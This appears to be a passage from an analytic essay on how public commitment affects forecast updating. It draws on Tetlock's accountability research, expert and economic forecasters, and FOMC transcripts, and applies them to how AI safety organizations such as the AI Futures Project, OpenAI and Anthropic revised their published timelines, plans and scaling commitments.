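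| Outcome accountability | 0.28 | 63% |
| Hybrid accountability | 0.30 | 61% |
| Process accountability | 0.33 | 59% |
| *Separate comparison:* outcome accountability | 0.28 | 62% |
| *Separate comparison:* no accountability | 0.41 | 55% |

The difference between outcome and process accountability was 0.23 standard deviations. The difference was less clear among individual forecasters, whose Brier scores differed by only about 0.02. Individuals in the two groups did not reliably differ on another measure of accuracy, which uses the distance between the forecast and the outcome without squaring it.

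The advantage of outcome accountability over process accountability grew with time. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. The hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group. In the group averages, the outcome group's lead over the process group also grew by about 0.04 between the day a question opened and the day it closed.

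That last result is the experiment's closest measure of updating, because most of the evidence on a question arrives while the question is open. It suggests that people held accountable for accuracy made better use of that evidence. But the researchers did not compare the size of each revision with the strength of the evidence behind it, so the result can't show whether the group held accountable for process revised its forecasts too little, too late or in the wrong direction.

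Dropout may also explain some of the gap. Among people working alone, 14% of the outcome group and 22% of the process group dropped out. If those who left the process group were unusually good forecasters, process accountability would have looked worse than it was.

The comparison with no accountability is much weaker. The researchers recruited the unaccountable forecasters through media coverage of the tournament, set fewer entry requirements for them and used a separate website. One passage of the paper says that the researchers randomly assigned these recruits to outcome accountability or none, but another says that assignment to the unaccountable group was not random. The unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback, and they might have improved if they had received their scores without being held accountable.

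Lack of training is a less likely explanation for the unaccountable forecasters' poor results, because another untrained group, which had outcome accountability, scored 0.27. Chang and colleagues estimate that, compared with no accountability, outcome accountability helped about twice as much as process accountability. This is only a rough guess because it combines the matched and unmatched groups.

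### Why recorded forecasts were easy to revise

Every forecaster in the tournament put a number on record, often months before the outcome was known. The students who wrote down how many peas they thought were in a bowl became less responsive to new information, but Chang and colleagues report that frequent updating in the tournament was associated with better performance. Econlib (2015), in a review of Tetlock's later book on the tournament's best forecasters, reports that commitment to updating and self-improvement was the strongest predictor of joining the top 2%, about three times as powerful as intelligence.

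These are correlations, and people who update often may also spend more time on the questions. Still, several features of the tournament made revision easier than it was for the students.

The scoring rewarded prompt revision because the researchers scored each forecast every day and averaged the daily scores over the life of the question. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, a forecaster has said 70%, and on day 50 she reads a report that should lower her estimate to 44%. If 44% is right, her expected average score is 0.63 if she stays at 70% and 0.56 if she updates immediately (lower is better). If she waits until day 90, it is about 0.62, so she loses most of the benefit of updating.

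Forecasters under outcome accountability received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month on average, and could see how they ranked. People in the process group learned how their questions resolved but did not receive a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended.

The frequent scores also removed a reason for forecasters to look consistent. In Falk and Zimmermann's model, an audience uses consistency to judge ability because it has no better evidence. In the tournament, the researchers could see who was accurate, so a forecaster gained nothing by repeating a number she no longer believed. The course had taught everyone to review forecasts as events unfolded, so revising them was part of doing the job well. With more than a hundred questions, no single mistake mattered much.

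The licensing group could reproduce some of this. It could forecast whether the agency will publish its rules on time, how many applications it will receive in its first quarter, and whether it will meet its deadlines, and then score itself. It could not score its belief that licensing makes AI development safer, because there is no date on which anyone will be able to say whether that belief was right. The group also has funders and journalists who read its forecasts, whereas the tournament's main audience was a team of researchers who wanted accurate numbers.

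The experiment can't rule out harm from early forecasts, because every group made them. To test for it, researchers could have some people forecast from the first day and others only read about the question until halfway through, then compare the two groups' forecasts over the second half. If recording a forecast slows updating even under good incentives, the late starters should be more accurate.

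Forecasters in the process accountability group were better at getting others to update, even though their own forecasts were slightly worse. When other forecasters read a justification from this group, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes improved the readers' accuracy about 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. This is an argument for hybrid accountability in organizations that work partly to inform others, because it kept most of the persuasiveness with little loss of accuracy.

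### Experts who set their own terms

Before the tournaments, Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics. They typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience, according to Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. For each question, they rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. On average, they did barely better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance.

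Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to describe how the experts thought. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" draw on many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. The foxes were more accurate than the hedgehogs but much less accurate than statistical models.

In one part of the project, Tetlock asked experts to make what he calls reputational bets. Before an outcome was known, each expert said how confident she was in her understanding of the situation, how likely the outcome was if she was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. By Bayes' rule, these three numbers determine how much the outcome should change her confidence. After the event, Tetlock asked her again how confident she was.

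The table shows how much the experts changed their views, as a percentage of the change their own earlier answers required. The figures come from LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*.

| | When the prediction was wrong | When the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |

Both kinds of expert changed their views too little, but only the hedgehogs responded very differently to good and bad news. They sometimes became more confident after being wrong.

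The discouraging report about the foreign regulator should lower the licensing group's confidence from 70% to 44%. A fox would go down to about 55%, and a hedgehog to 65%. A reassuring report should raise the group's confidence to 82%. A fox would go up to 77%, and a hedgehog to 80%.

Before opening the report, someone who updates correctly can't expect it to make them more confident on average, because the possible rise and fall in confidence balance out. The fox can expect almost no change either, since she shrinks both by about the same proportion. The hedgehog, however, can expect to gain about five percentage points of confidence. After many such reports, she could be much more confident than the evidence justified. These figures apply the averages from Tetlock's experts to an imaginary case, so they illustrate the pattern and don't predict what any real group would do.

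LeCompte also reports that experts tended to forecast as if their own view were certainly correct. If the group is only 70% confident in its view, it should put the chance of a reassuring report at 68%, to allow for the possibility that it is wrong. An expert who forgets this will say 80%, which is the chance if her view is correct, and will have more to explain when the discouraging report arrives.

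LeCompte lists seven explanations the experts gave. The table applies them to a group that wrongly predicted the licensing agency would meet its deadlines.

| Excuse | How the group might use it |
|---|---|
| The test was unfair | Congress never gave the agency the budget we had assumed. |
| An outside shock intervened | Nobody could have foreseen the government shutdown. |
| It was a close call | The agency missed most deadlines by only a few days. |
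| Off on timing | It will meet them next year. |
| The future is unpredictable | No one can forecast how a new agency will perform. |
| It was the right mistake to make | Doubting the agency might have killed a law we needed. |
| Bad luck | Two senior officials happened to resign. |

Any of these could be true. A government shutdown would make missed deadlines weaker evidence of incompetence. But experts mostly used them in their own favor. They argued that their own errors were near misses but did not let their rivals say the same, and they rarely asked whether their correct predictions had only been lucky. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock gave partial credit for claimed near misses, the hedgehogs caught up with the foxes only if he made the adjustments implausibly large.

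Experts also remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and their rivals' forecasts as less accurate. A written record can correct such memories. Ebersole gives this as the reason people learned more from their anagram scores when they had predicted them in advance. But an expert who is shown her old forecast can still say that she just got the timing wrong.

These results also bear on the proposal that the licensing group make a reputational bet by writing down, before it opens the report, how likely bad news is if its forecast is right and how likely if it is wrong. Tetlock's experts made such bets, but then revised their beliefs much less than the bets required. Ebersole had more success when he asked participants to evaluate new studies before they knew the results. However, his participants were judging other people's research and probably had less at stake than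 experts whose own predictions had failed.

Tetlock's data can't show whether the bets helped, because he had no comparison group of experts who made predictions without saying how much the outcomes should change their views. Such experts might have changed their views even less. For the same reason, the data can't show that stating a prediction made the experts stubborn. They may have been just as stubborn about opinions they had kept to themselves.

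The fox's way of thinking is not always safer either. When Tetlock had experts imagine detailed scenarios, they came to see those scenarios as more likely, and foxes did this more than hedgehogs. Some experts' probabilities for a set of alternatives ended up totaling well over 100%. A group that revised its view after every vivid account of how licensing might fail would also be updating badly, by changing its view too much rather than too little.

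### Four months of argument about existential risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to forecast questions whose answers might not be known for decades. About half were "superforecasters," who had excellent records on short-term questions in earlier tournaments, and the rest were mostly experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They estimated, among other things, the chance that each of these would cause human extinction by 2100.

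According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants first recorded forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups. Finally, the organizers merged superforecaster groups with expert groups, and the participants debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. The organizers rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that helped others.

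Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after four months, AI experts and superforecasters had not materially changed each other's minds. The median AI expert finished with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction by 2100 as if it won't.

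Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were methodically weighing evidence. They argue that it makes more sense if people look to confirm what they already believe when results are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long-term risk.

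This fits well with Chang and colleagues' experiment. Superforecasters had earned their reputations partly by changing their minds often, so they were probably capable of it here too, but the task had changed. In the earlier tournament they received a score within months, whereas nobody will be able to score a forecast about 2100 in time to affect their reputations.

But people can update properly and still not converge. If each side already knew the other's main arguments, hearing them again should not have moved anyone very much. The two sides may also have disagreed about something that four months of discussion could not settle, such as how often new technologies that look dangerous turn out to be dangerous.

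A smaller follow-up, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), supports this more charitable reading. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Again, neither side moved much. By their own estimates, even one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point. So they did not expect the near future to reveal much about who was right.

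Tetlock's earlier experts estimated in advance how much an event should change their beliefs, then changed them by less than that. These participants may well do the same. Researchers will be able to check, because some of the participants' questions will have answers by 2030.

The 2022 tournament has the same gap on timing as the others. Everyone recorded a forecast before the debates, and many participants had probably held their views for years. If half the participants had debated before forecasting, the organizers could have tested whether early forecasts made people less open to argument.

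### What the first answers revealed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

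The results don't support the conclusion that the experts were also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Across all participants, those who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did worse.

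That test is weak, though. Many of the questions had little to do with AI, so skill at answering them might not carry over to judging AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. If the questions didn't separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones well, there would be little correlation to find. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, which suggests that much of each person's error was peculiar to that person.

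The AI results give both groups a reason to change some of their beliefs. The experts gave an Olympiad gold medal by mid-2025 almost four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Someone who was undecided about which group better understood the pace of AI should now lean toward the experts. It is harder to say how much this should affect a forecast of extinction, because faster progress does not necessarily mean greater danger, and on that question each group could find an excuse on Tetlock's list.

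Learning the results may not be enough to correct a forecaster's errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a project in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers' probabilities were more realistic, but the superforecasters still underestimated it. The researchers may have learned more from the same results because they understood what had caused the progress, although two years of forecasts on a few benchmarks can't establish that.

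### Central bankers who learned they were on the record

None of these studies compares people before and after they became accountable, but an accident at the Federal Reserve let economists do so. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets U.S. interest rates, taped its meetings so that the staff could write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In the fall of 1993, they learned that the Fed had kept transcripts for years. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

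Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software that sorts speech into topics to compare what members said before and after the news. The economists expected two opposite effects, which they call discipline and conformity. Members who knew that outsiders would read their words might prepare more thoroughly (discipline), but they might also avoid saying anything that could look foolish later (conformity).

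Members gave their own assessments of the economy in one main part of the meetings and debated what to do about interest rates in the other. The economists focused on members with less experience at the Fed, expecting them to react more strongly because they had more of a reputation still to build.

They found both effects. In the discussion of the economy, the less experienced members covered more topics and referred to more data, as if they had prepared more carefully. In the debate over interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to the subjects that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, raised. The economists also measured influence by checking whether other members later took up topics a member had introduced. The less experienced members became more influential after the change, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

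Tetlock's model reasonably explains this pattern. Before a meeting, a member had time to study and did not know how readers would judge her assessment five years later. During the interest-rate debate, she faced a powerful chairman whose preference was often clear, and she knew any awkward remark would stay on the record. A public record may therefore have improved how members prepared but discouraged them from thinking aloud together.

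If so, the policy group might do well to tell its staff that it will publish their memos on licensing but keep no public record of the meeting where they argue about them. Staff would prepare the memos more carefully, and in the meeting they could try out an objection without having to defend it in public later.

Comparing members with different amounts of experience makes the study more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison. Other things changed in the same period. In February 1994, for instance, the Fed began announcing its interest-rate decisions right after its meetings. But such changes can explain the results only if they affected newer members differently than experienced ones.

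The larger limitation is that transcripts record only what people say. A member who stopped raising objections may still have had them, and one who quoted more data may have chosen it to support a conclusion she had already reached. The study also doesn't measure whether members changed their minds more readily during meetings or set better interest rates. It provides evidence about how accountability known in advance affects preparation and debate, but not about whether people are slower to update a position after publishing it.

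### Professional forecasters and small revisions

Economic forecasters publish predictions of inflation and growth and then revise them every few months, which leaves a long record of how people treat their own earlier statements. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a simple way to test whether forecasters revise enough. If a forecaster has taken all the available evidence into account, her next revision should be as unpredictable as the next piece of news. If her upward revisions tend to be followed by more upward revisions, she is revising too slowly.

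The licensing group's shaded forecasts, which fall from 70% to 57%, 50% and 47% under Jain's formula, would fail this test. Each revision is downward and about half as large as the last, so anyone who noticed the pattern after the first revision could predict the second.

Average forecasts of the economy show this kind of slowness. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) found that when American forecasters raised their average forecast of inflation, they usually raised it too little, and inflation came in higher than the new forecast.

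However, an average forecast can move slowly even when every forecaster updates perfectly on the information they have. Suppose ten groups all say 70%. Five read the report on the foreign regulator this month and go straight to 44%, and the other five do the same next month. The average falls to 57% and then to 44%, as if the groups had been reluctant to revise. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's own explanation is similar. They think forecasters receive information late or imperfectly, which doesn't require anyone to be stubborn.

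Researchers have to follow individual forecasters to test whether they are reluctant to revise. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) did this in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* and found that individuals typically revised too much, even for variables where the average forecast moved too little. Müller and Kirchgässner's work on German forecasts, by contrast, supports the view that forecasters are reluctant to revise. The evidence doesn't justify a general claim that professionals stick to their published numbers.

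The setting may explain part of the disagreement. The main American survey publishes individual forecasts under code numbers, so its forecasters do not have to explain a reversal to the public, as a research institute that publishes under its own name does. If people revise too little because they are protecting their reputations, the reluctance should be stronger among named forecasters, who most resemble a policy group.

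Comparing named and anonymous forecasters would not show whether making an early forecast affects later ones, because both groups have already given a number by the time they revise. Economists could learn more by comparing forecasters who join a survey partway through a year with those already in it. Both groups would see the same news, but only the existing members would have an earlier forecast to protect. If the newcomers' first forecasts were regularly closer to the eventual result, and the two groups were equally skilled, the existing members' earlier forecasts would be a likely reason.

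## How AI safety organizations have announced forecasts, plans and commitments

AI safety organizations also publish and revise their views, and a few have left enough of a record to trace how they did so. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts when AI will match human experts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a plan for advanced AI in 2023 after showing a draft to a critic. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, wrote down safety commitments the same year and has since revised them.

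These are some of the most visible organizations in the field. A group that quietly changed its mind, or decided not to publish, would leave no record, and there is no comparison group of organizations that held the same views but kept them private. The cases therefore can't show whether announcing a view makes an organization slower to change it, but they do show which statements organizations revised and what reasons they gave.

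### The AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a detailed scenario in which AI takes over writing software and then becomes far more capable than people, all within 2027. They drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. They sent the full draft and its background research to Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of AI progress, and after publication they offered prizes for the best competing scenarios.

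Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, began the first draft of the scenario *AI 2027* in January 2024. His median forecast for AI matching top human experts was then 2027, meaning he thought there was an even chance of it happening by that year. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and most of his co-authors had later medians.

*AI 2027* kept its story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the single most likely year and because, as one of the team admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the date "would be annoying to change." The team had considered moving everything back by a year, but decided that this would take a lot of work and barely affect the implications. Kokotajlo could quickly change his own estimate, but changing the date in the story would have meant rewriting it, so the draft had committed the team to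 a date before they published anything.

The most likely year in a forecast can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of 2029 and 2030. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030 because she gives only a 45% chance to earlier dates. The scenario gave its authors' later medians in a footnote, and in November 2025 they added a note near the top to explain the difference. They later accepted that they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

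### Revisions in both directions

The table shows how the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the figures for expert-level AI up to January 2026, and the rest come from the group's later updates. "Expert-level AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "automated coder" is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than give it up. An "automated researcher" is as useful for AI research, and could replace even a team of the world's best researchers.

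| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Expert-level AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | Expert-level AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Expert-level AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Expert-level AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
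| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Automated researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In 2025 both forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 after corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. An outside critic had also persuaded the group to drop one of its arguments that progress would accelerate. Kokotajlo explained in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

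These revisions are hard to explain as self-interest. Each one made the title *AI 2027* look more premature. The group also wants governments to act urgently, and that is easier to argue for if the danger is close.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave several reasons for moving its forecasts earlier again in April. The research organization METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, and now thought it was doubling every four. He also reduced the length of tasks that an automated coder must complete with 80% reliability, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. An outsider can check the doubling time against METR's data, but would find it harder to judge how impressed he should have been.

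In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had added two ways of forecasting the automated coder, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the forecasters conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views when they chose the model's numbers. They had tried to choose these without looking at the results, although Lifland had already seen the output of a simpler version.

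The same update clarified that the forecasts would from then on assume AI development went as fast as technically possible. The forecasters had not previously agreed on whether to account for governments slowing it down, so dates forecast before and after August are not exactly comparable.

### The November 2026 forecast

The largest change came less than three months later. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, who made the group's boldest forecast, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

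All the authors now expected an automated researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of an automated researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

Because the group had published its model, it could work out how far the new evidence should move the forecast. The model generates many possible futures, and the group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for an automated researcher in those futures was February 2027. The date was later when the group kept only futures that also matched an estimated speedup of 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

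This works much like one of Tetlock's reputational bets, since the August model already implied how much a surprise in November should matter. However, a model that gave what happened such a small chance may be wrong in other ways, and the authors had not firmly concluded where it failed. METR's estimate was also rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modeling might contain errors. Corrections had already helped move Lifland's date by two years in 2025.

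### Whether the group revised too slowly

Nordhaus's test of whether one revision predicts the next gives a rough check on whether Kokotajlo moved his date too little at each step. He moved it later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, and then earlier three times. In five of the six pairs of consecutive revisions, both went in the same direction. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, at least five pairs would match about 11% of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence that he moved too little.

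A median date can also move later through no fault of the forecaster. If she thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already, her median will move a year later for every year that passes without it. But Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years in the nine months after April 2025, so the passage of time would account for less than a third of the change.

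The August update also included forecasts from Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his for the first time and so had no earlier ones to defend. His median date for an automated coder was January 2029, between those of his two colleagues. If their old forecasts had skewed both colleagues' new ones in the same direction, one might expect a newcomer's to fall outside their range. But a single newcomer who works closely with the other two is very little evidence.

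In mid-2024, Lifland moved his median for expert-level AI from 2038 to 2035. He later could not remember exactly why, but thought it was partly because he had spent time around people who expected AI sooner. They may have given him good arguments, or he may have conformed. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views, because he thought AI safety tended to attract those who expected rapid progress. He kept no record of what changed his mind in 2024, so he can't tell which explanation is right.

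The group has also graded its own scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. The average over individual predictions was 75%, but they thought that method less reliable and led with the less flattering figure. By August they put the speed at 70–90%. Their biggest error was to expect AI to become much more prominent in public opinion than a survey showed, and they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey. Tetlock's experts similarly complained that the test was unfair, although here it may well be true. They conceded without making excuses that they had been wrong to predict that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

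### Forecasters with little to defend

People who had taken no public position on AI made less accurate forecasts. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

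Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

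Slow updating about AI can't be due only to public stances, because survey respondents have also updated slowly, and they have no published forecast to protect and no campaign that depends on their answers. Most of the people in the existential risk tournament who underestimated AI's performance at the Mathematical Olympiad were also not known for any opinion about AI.

Todd's public position did not lead him to overestimate AI progress. In March 2025 he wrote that there was a significant chance of AI matching humans in general by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. That August, on a forecasting panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that he was unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose numbers about halfway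 between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025 he had stopped doing this, and his forecasts improved.

Todd's comparison measures how wrong people were, not how slowly they updated. A researcher who answered "2054" in 2024 may have ignored years of progress, or may have responded sensibly to evidence that contained little sign of what was coming. Company leaders also had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, so they would have scored well in this period even if they had ignored the evidence. Todd also chose which forecasts to score.

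### Plans for aligning AI

Plans are harder to check than forecasts because they often contain no number or date. In December 2022, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, challenged the AI laboratories Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans for alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI had published its approach that August. MIRI disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for stating it.

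MIRI suspected that the other two companies had no real plan, and apparently did not ask them before saying so. One reader objected that a few emails could have settled the question. The MIRI researcher who had posted the challenge replied that private review leads people to adjust their drafts toward what everyone else thinks and to replace their real reasons with more respectable ones, so readers mistake one widely shared opinion for several independent ones. He preferred to publish unfinished thoughts and correct them in public. He said people should trust MIRI's judgment less if the companies turned out to have plans. The reader answered that vague hunches and first impressions are especially harmful on uncertain subjects.

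Tetlock's research supports part of each argument. Writers tend to conform when they know their reviewers' opinions, as the MIRI researcher feared. But publishing a first impression also commits the writer to it, so he would have found it easier to drop his suspicion about the companies if he had checked it privately first. His offer to lose credit for a mistake would help only if readers remembered to hold him to it.

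Anthropic published a long account of its approach to safety in March 2023, and members of DeepMind's alignment team outlined theirs the same month. It is not known whether they did so because of the challenge.

OpenAI published its broader plan, "Planning for AGI and beyond," in February 2023. The company defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shown a draft to Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time. Soares later published his comments next to the draft and final wording, leaving out some passages at Altman's request. The table gives four of the changes between the draft and the final version.

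| Draft | Soares's comment | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be "an amplifier of human will" | Increasing everyone's power at once would not ensure a good future | AGI should be "an amplifier of humanity" |
| Releasing weaker systems first would "avoid" having only one chance to get things right | It would not avoid this | It would "minimize" such situations |
| Safety and capabilities often have to advance together | Capabilities tend to run far ahead | Adds that safety progress must increase relative to capability progress |
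| OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing systems shifted | Too vague to understand | Adds "around continuous deployment" |

Soares concluded that Altman had reworded sentences so that people with different views could accept them, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own mind on the main disagreements. Most of the changes support this conclusion. OpenAI kept its strategy of releasing increasingly capable systems step by step, which Soares had repeatedly criticized. The clearest exception is the sentence about safety progress, which added a goal. Soares was one of several people who reviewed drafts, so he may not have caused every change, and only Altman knows whether his views changed.

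Altman asked for criticism after he had written down a view but before he published it, and he could easily have found out what Soares thought. Under those conditions, the social contingency model predicts some mixture of defending the view and accommodating the critic. Rewording a sentence is an easy way to do both. Soares may have been accommodating too. He later decided that he had not stated his disagreements bluntly enough, and added harsher versions when he published his comments.

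The last row of the table matters most for updating. The added words specify which plan might change, but not what evidence would change it. Almost four years later, neither readers nor OpenAI's staff can tell from this wording whether OpenAI has met its condition.

### Anthropic's written commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with help from ARC Evals (now METR). The policy sorted AI systems into safety levels by how dangerous they could be, and set out the protections each level needed. If tests showed that its models had become more capable than its protections could handle, Anthropic would pause training until the protections caught up. The policy allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development threatened an imminent catastrophe. Any change to the policy needed board approval.

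The company has since changed the policy several times. In October 2024, it extended the maximum interval between some rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that frequent tests had left its teams too little time for thorough ones. In May 2025, about a week before it released the first model that needed its third level of protection, it narrowed the range of insider attackers that this level had to stop.

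Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, changed the policy's central promise. The company must now delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world might end up less safe.

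All these changes made the policy easier to comply with, although version 3 also introduced regular public reports on risk. They may still have been honest updates. In 2023, Anthropic could reasonably have hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and by 2026 it had learned how far they had. The timing of the May 2025 change makes it harder to see as an honest update. Outsiders could judge all the changes better if Anthropic had written down in 2023 what evidence would justify relaxing the promise to pause. The emergency exception was a small step in that direction, but it concerned a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, which is very different from competition with other American companies.

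A commitment also needs someone who can ask whether the company has kept it. An Anthropic employee described the company's procedure in comments on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a running thread by Oliver Habryka on the forum LessWrong. Staff could report violations anonymously through an outside website, and the reports went to the executive in charge of the policy. If the person reporting didn't trust him, the report could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. The employee agreed that someone with a complaint about the chief executive might want another contact, and offered to suggest adding one. In Tetlock's terms, this audience was well informed but consisted largely of people already committed to the company's decisions.

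### A delay and an experiment

On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary measures and proposed principles for a law. He described the measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalize over time.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that its next models needed better alignment and better protection against theft than it could then provide. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced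 AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

The delay had already begun when Amodei announced it, so public criticism could no longer affect the original decision. It could still affect how long the delay lasted, because "at least six weeks" set only a minimum.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the company is adopting this wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that it could grow over time. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

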